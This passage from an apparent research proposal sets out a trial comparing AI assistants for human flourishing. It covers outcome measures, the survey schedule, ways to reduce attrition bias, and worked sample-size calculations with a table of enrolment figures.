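The twelve-question flourishing score is a fairer main outcome than the latent functions, which would favor the role-finding assistant because it is designed to raise them. The latent functions and the counts can then help explain any difference in the score. People who find paid work should stay in the trial, since helping them get a job may be the best thing an assistant can do for them.

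Everyone would answer the same questions at the start and after one, three, six and nine months. Access to the assistant would end after six months, so the last survey would show what remains without it. For example, it would show whether people still go to the workshop without reminders, or had relied on the assistant more than it seemed. Participants should know the end date from the beginning and keep their conversations and contacts, so that they don't suffer the sudden loss that users of AI companions have.

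Two problems could make the role-finding assistant look better than it is. People without a new assistant may be disappointed and drop out, so all three groups should get the same pay for each survey. The third group, which gets no new assistant, could also receive the more successful one after the last survey. The other problem is that users of the role-finding assistant might take the only volunteer places in town, leaving none for anyone else. Recruiting a few people in each of many towns would reduce this competition.

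### How many people it needs

For a simple comparison of two groups at the end of the trial, the number of people needed in each is

*n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²*

Here *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting, in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size *d*. If *d* is 0.10, about the size of the effect on loneliness when people gave up AI assistants, *n* is about 1,570 people per group. A difference of 0.10 would move an average person from the 50th to the 54th percentile, which is small for one person but worthwhile for cheap software with millions of users. If *d* is 0.20, *n* falls to about 390, because doubling *d* divides *n* by four.

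The trial needs that many people to still be answering at the end. In Zhang and colleagues' survey of Character.AI users, only 37% of participants answered again a year later. At that rate, the trial would have to enrol about 4,240 people per group, or 12,700 in all.

Asking the same people repeatedly brings the number down. Much of the variation in flourishing comes from lasting differences between people, and their answers at the start allow researchers to subtract part of it. Averaging several later surveys also smooths out good and bad weeks. If any two of a person's scores have a correlation of *r*, and there are *m* surveys after the first, researchers can multiply *n* by

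*(1 + (m − 1)r) / m − r²*

Suppose *r* is 0.6, a guess that a pilot study should check. The multiplier is then 0.64 with one later survey and 0.37 with three. The table gives the number of people per group, including a more optimistic case in which 71% stay in the study, as in Zhao and colleagues' much shorter experiment.

| Surveys used | Must finish | Enrol if 71% stay | Enrol if 37% stay |
|---|---|---|---|
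| Last one only | 1,570 | 2,220 | 4,240 |
| First and last | 1,005 | 1,420 | 2,720 |
| First and average of three later ones | 587 | 830 | 1,590 |

The bottom row applies to the average benefit over the six months of access, which the three surveys during that time would measure. That average would understate a benefit that grows. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the difference in how many people participants saw each day widened over the two weeks. Finding out what lasts requires the numbers in the middle row, because there is only one survey at nine months.

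Those numbers also depend on the researchers choosing one main comparison in advance, between the two assistants. If they test all three pairs of groups and want to keep the overall risk of a false positive at 5%, a simple correction raises 1,570 to about 2,090. The other figures also rise by about a third.

Enrolling more people makes up for the number who drop out, but it doesn't correct the bias if those who leave differ from those who stay. If the most depressed users of one assistant stop answering, that assistant will seem to have improved its users' mood. Money is therefore better spent on keeping people in the trial than on recruiting replacements. The middle row's total for three groups is 4,260 people if 71% stay. Paying each of them $20 for each of five surveys would cost at most $426,000. That is affordable for research of this kind. For example, Schwartz Reisman Institute's *SRI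 research leads ask whether AI can support human flourishing* describes a three-year project on AI and long-term well-being with a budget of $3.6 million.
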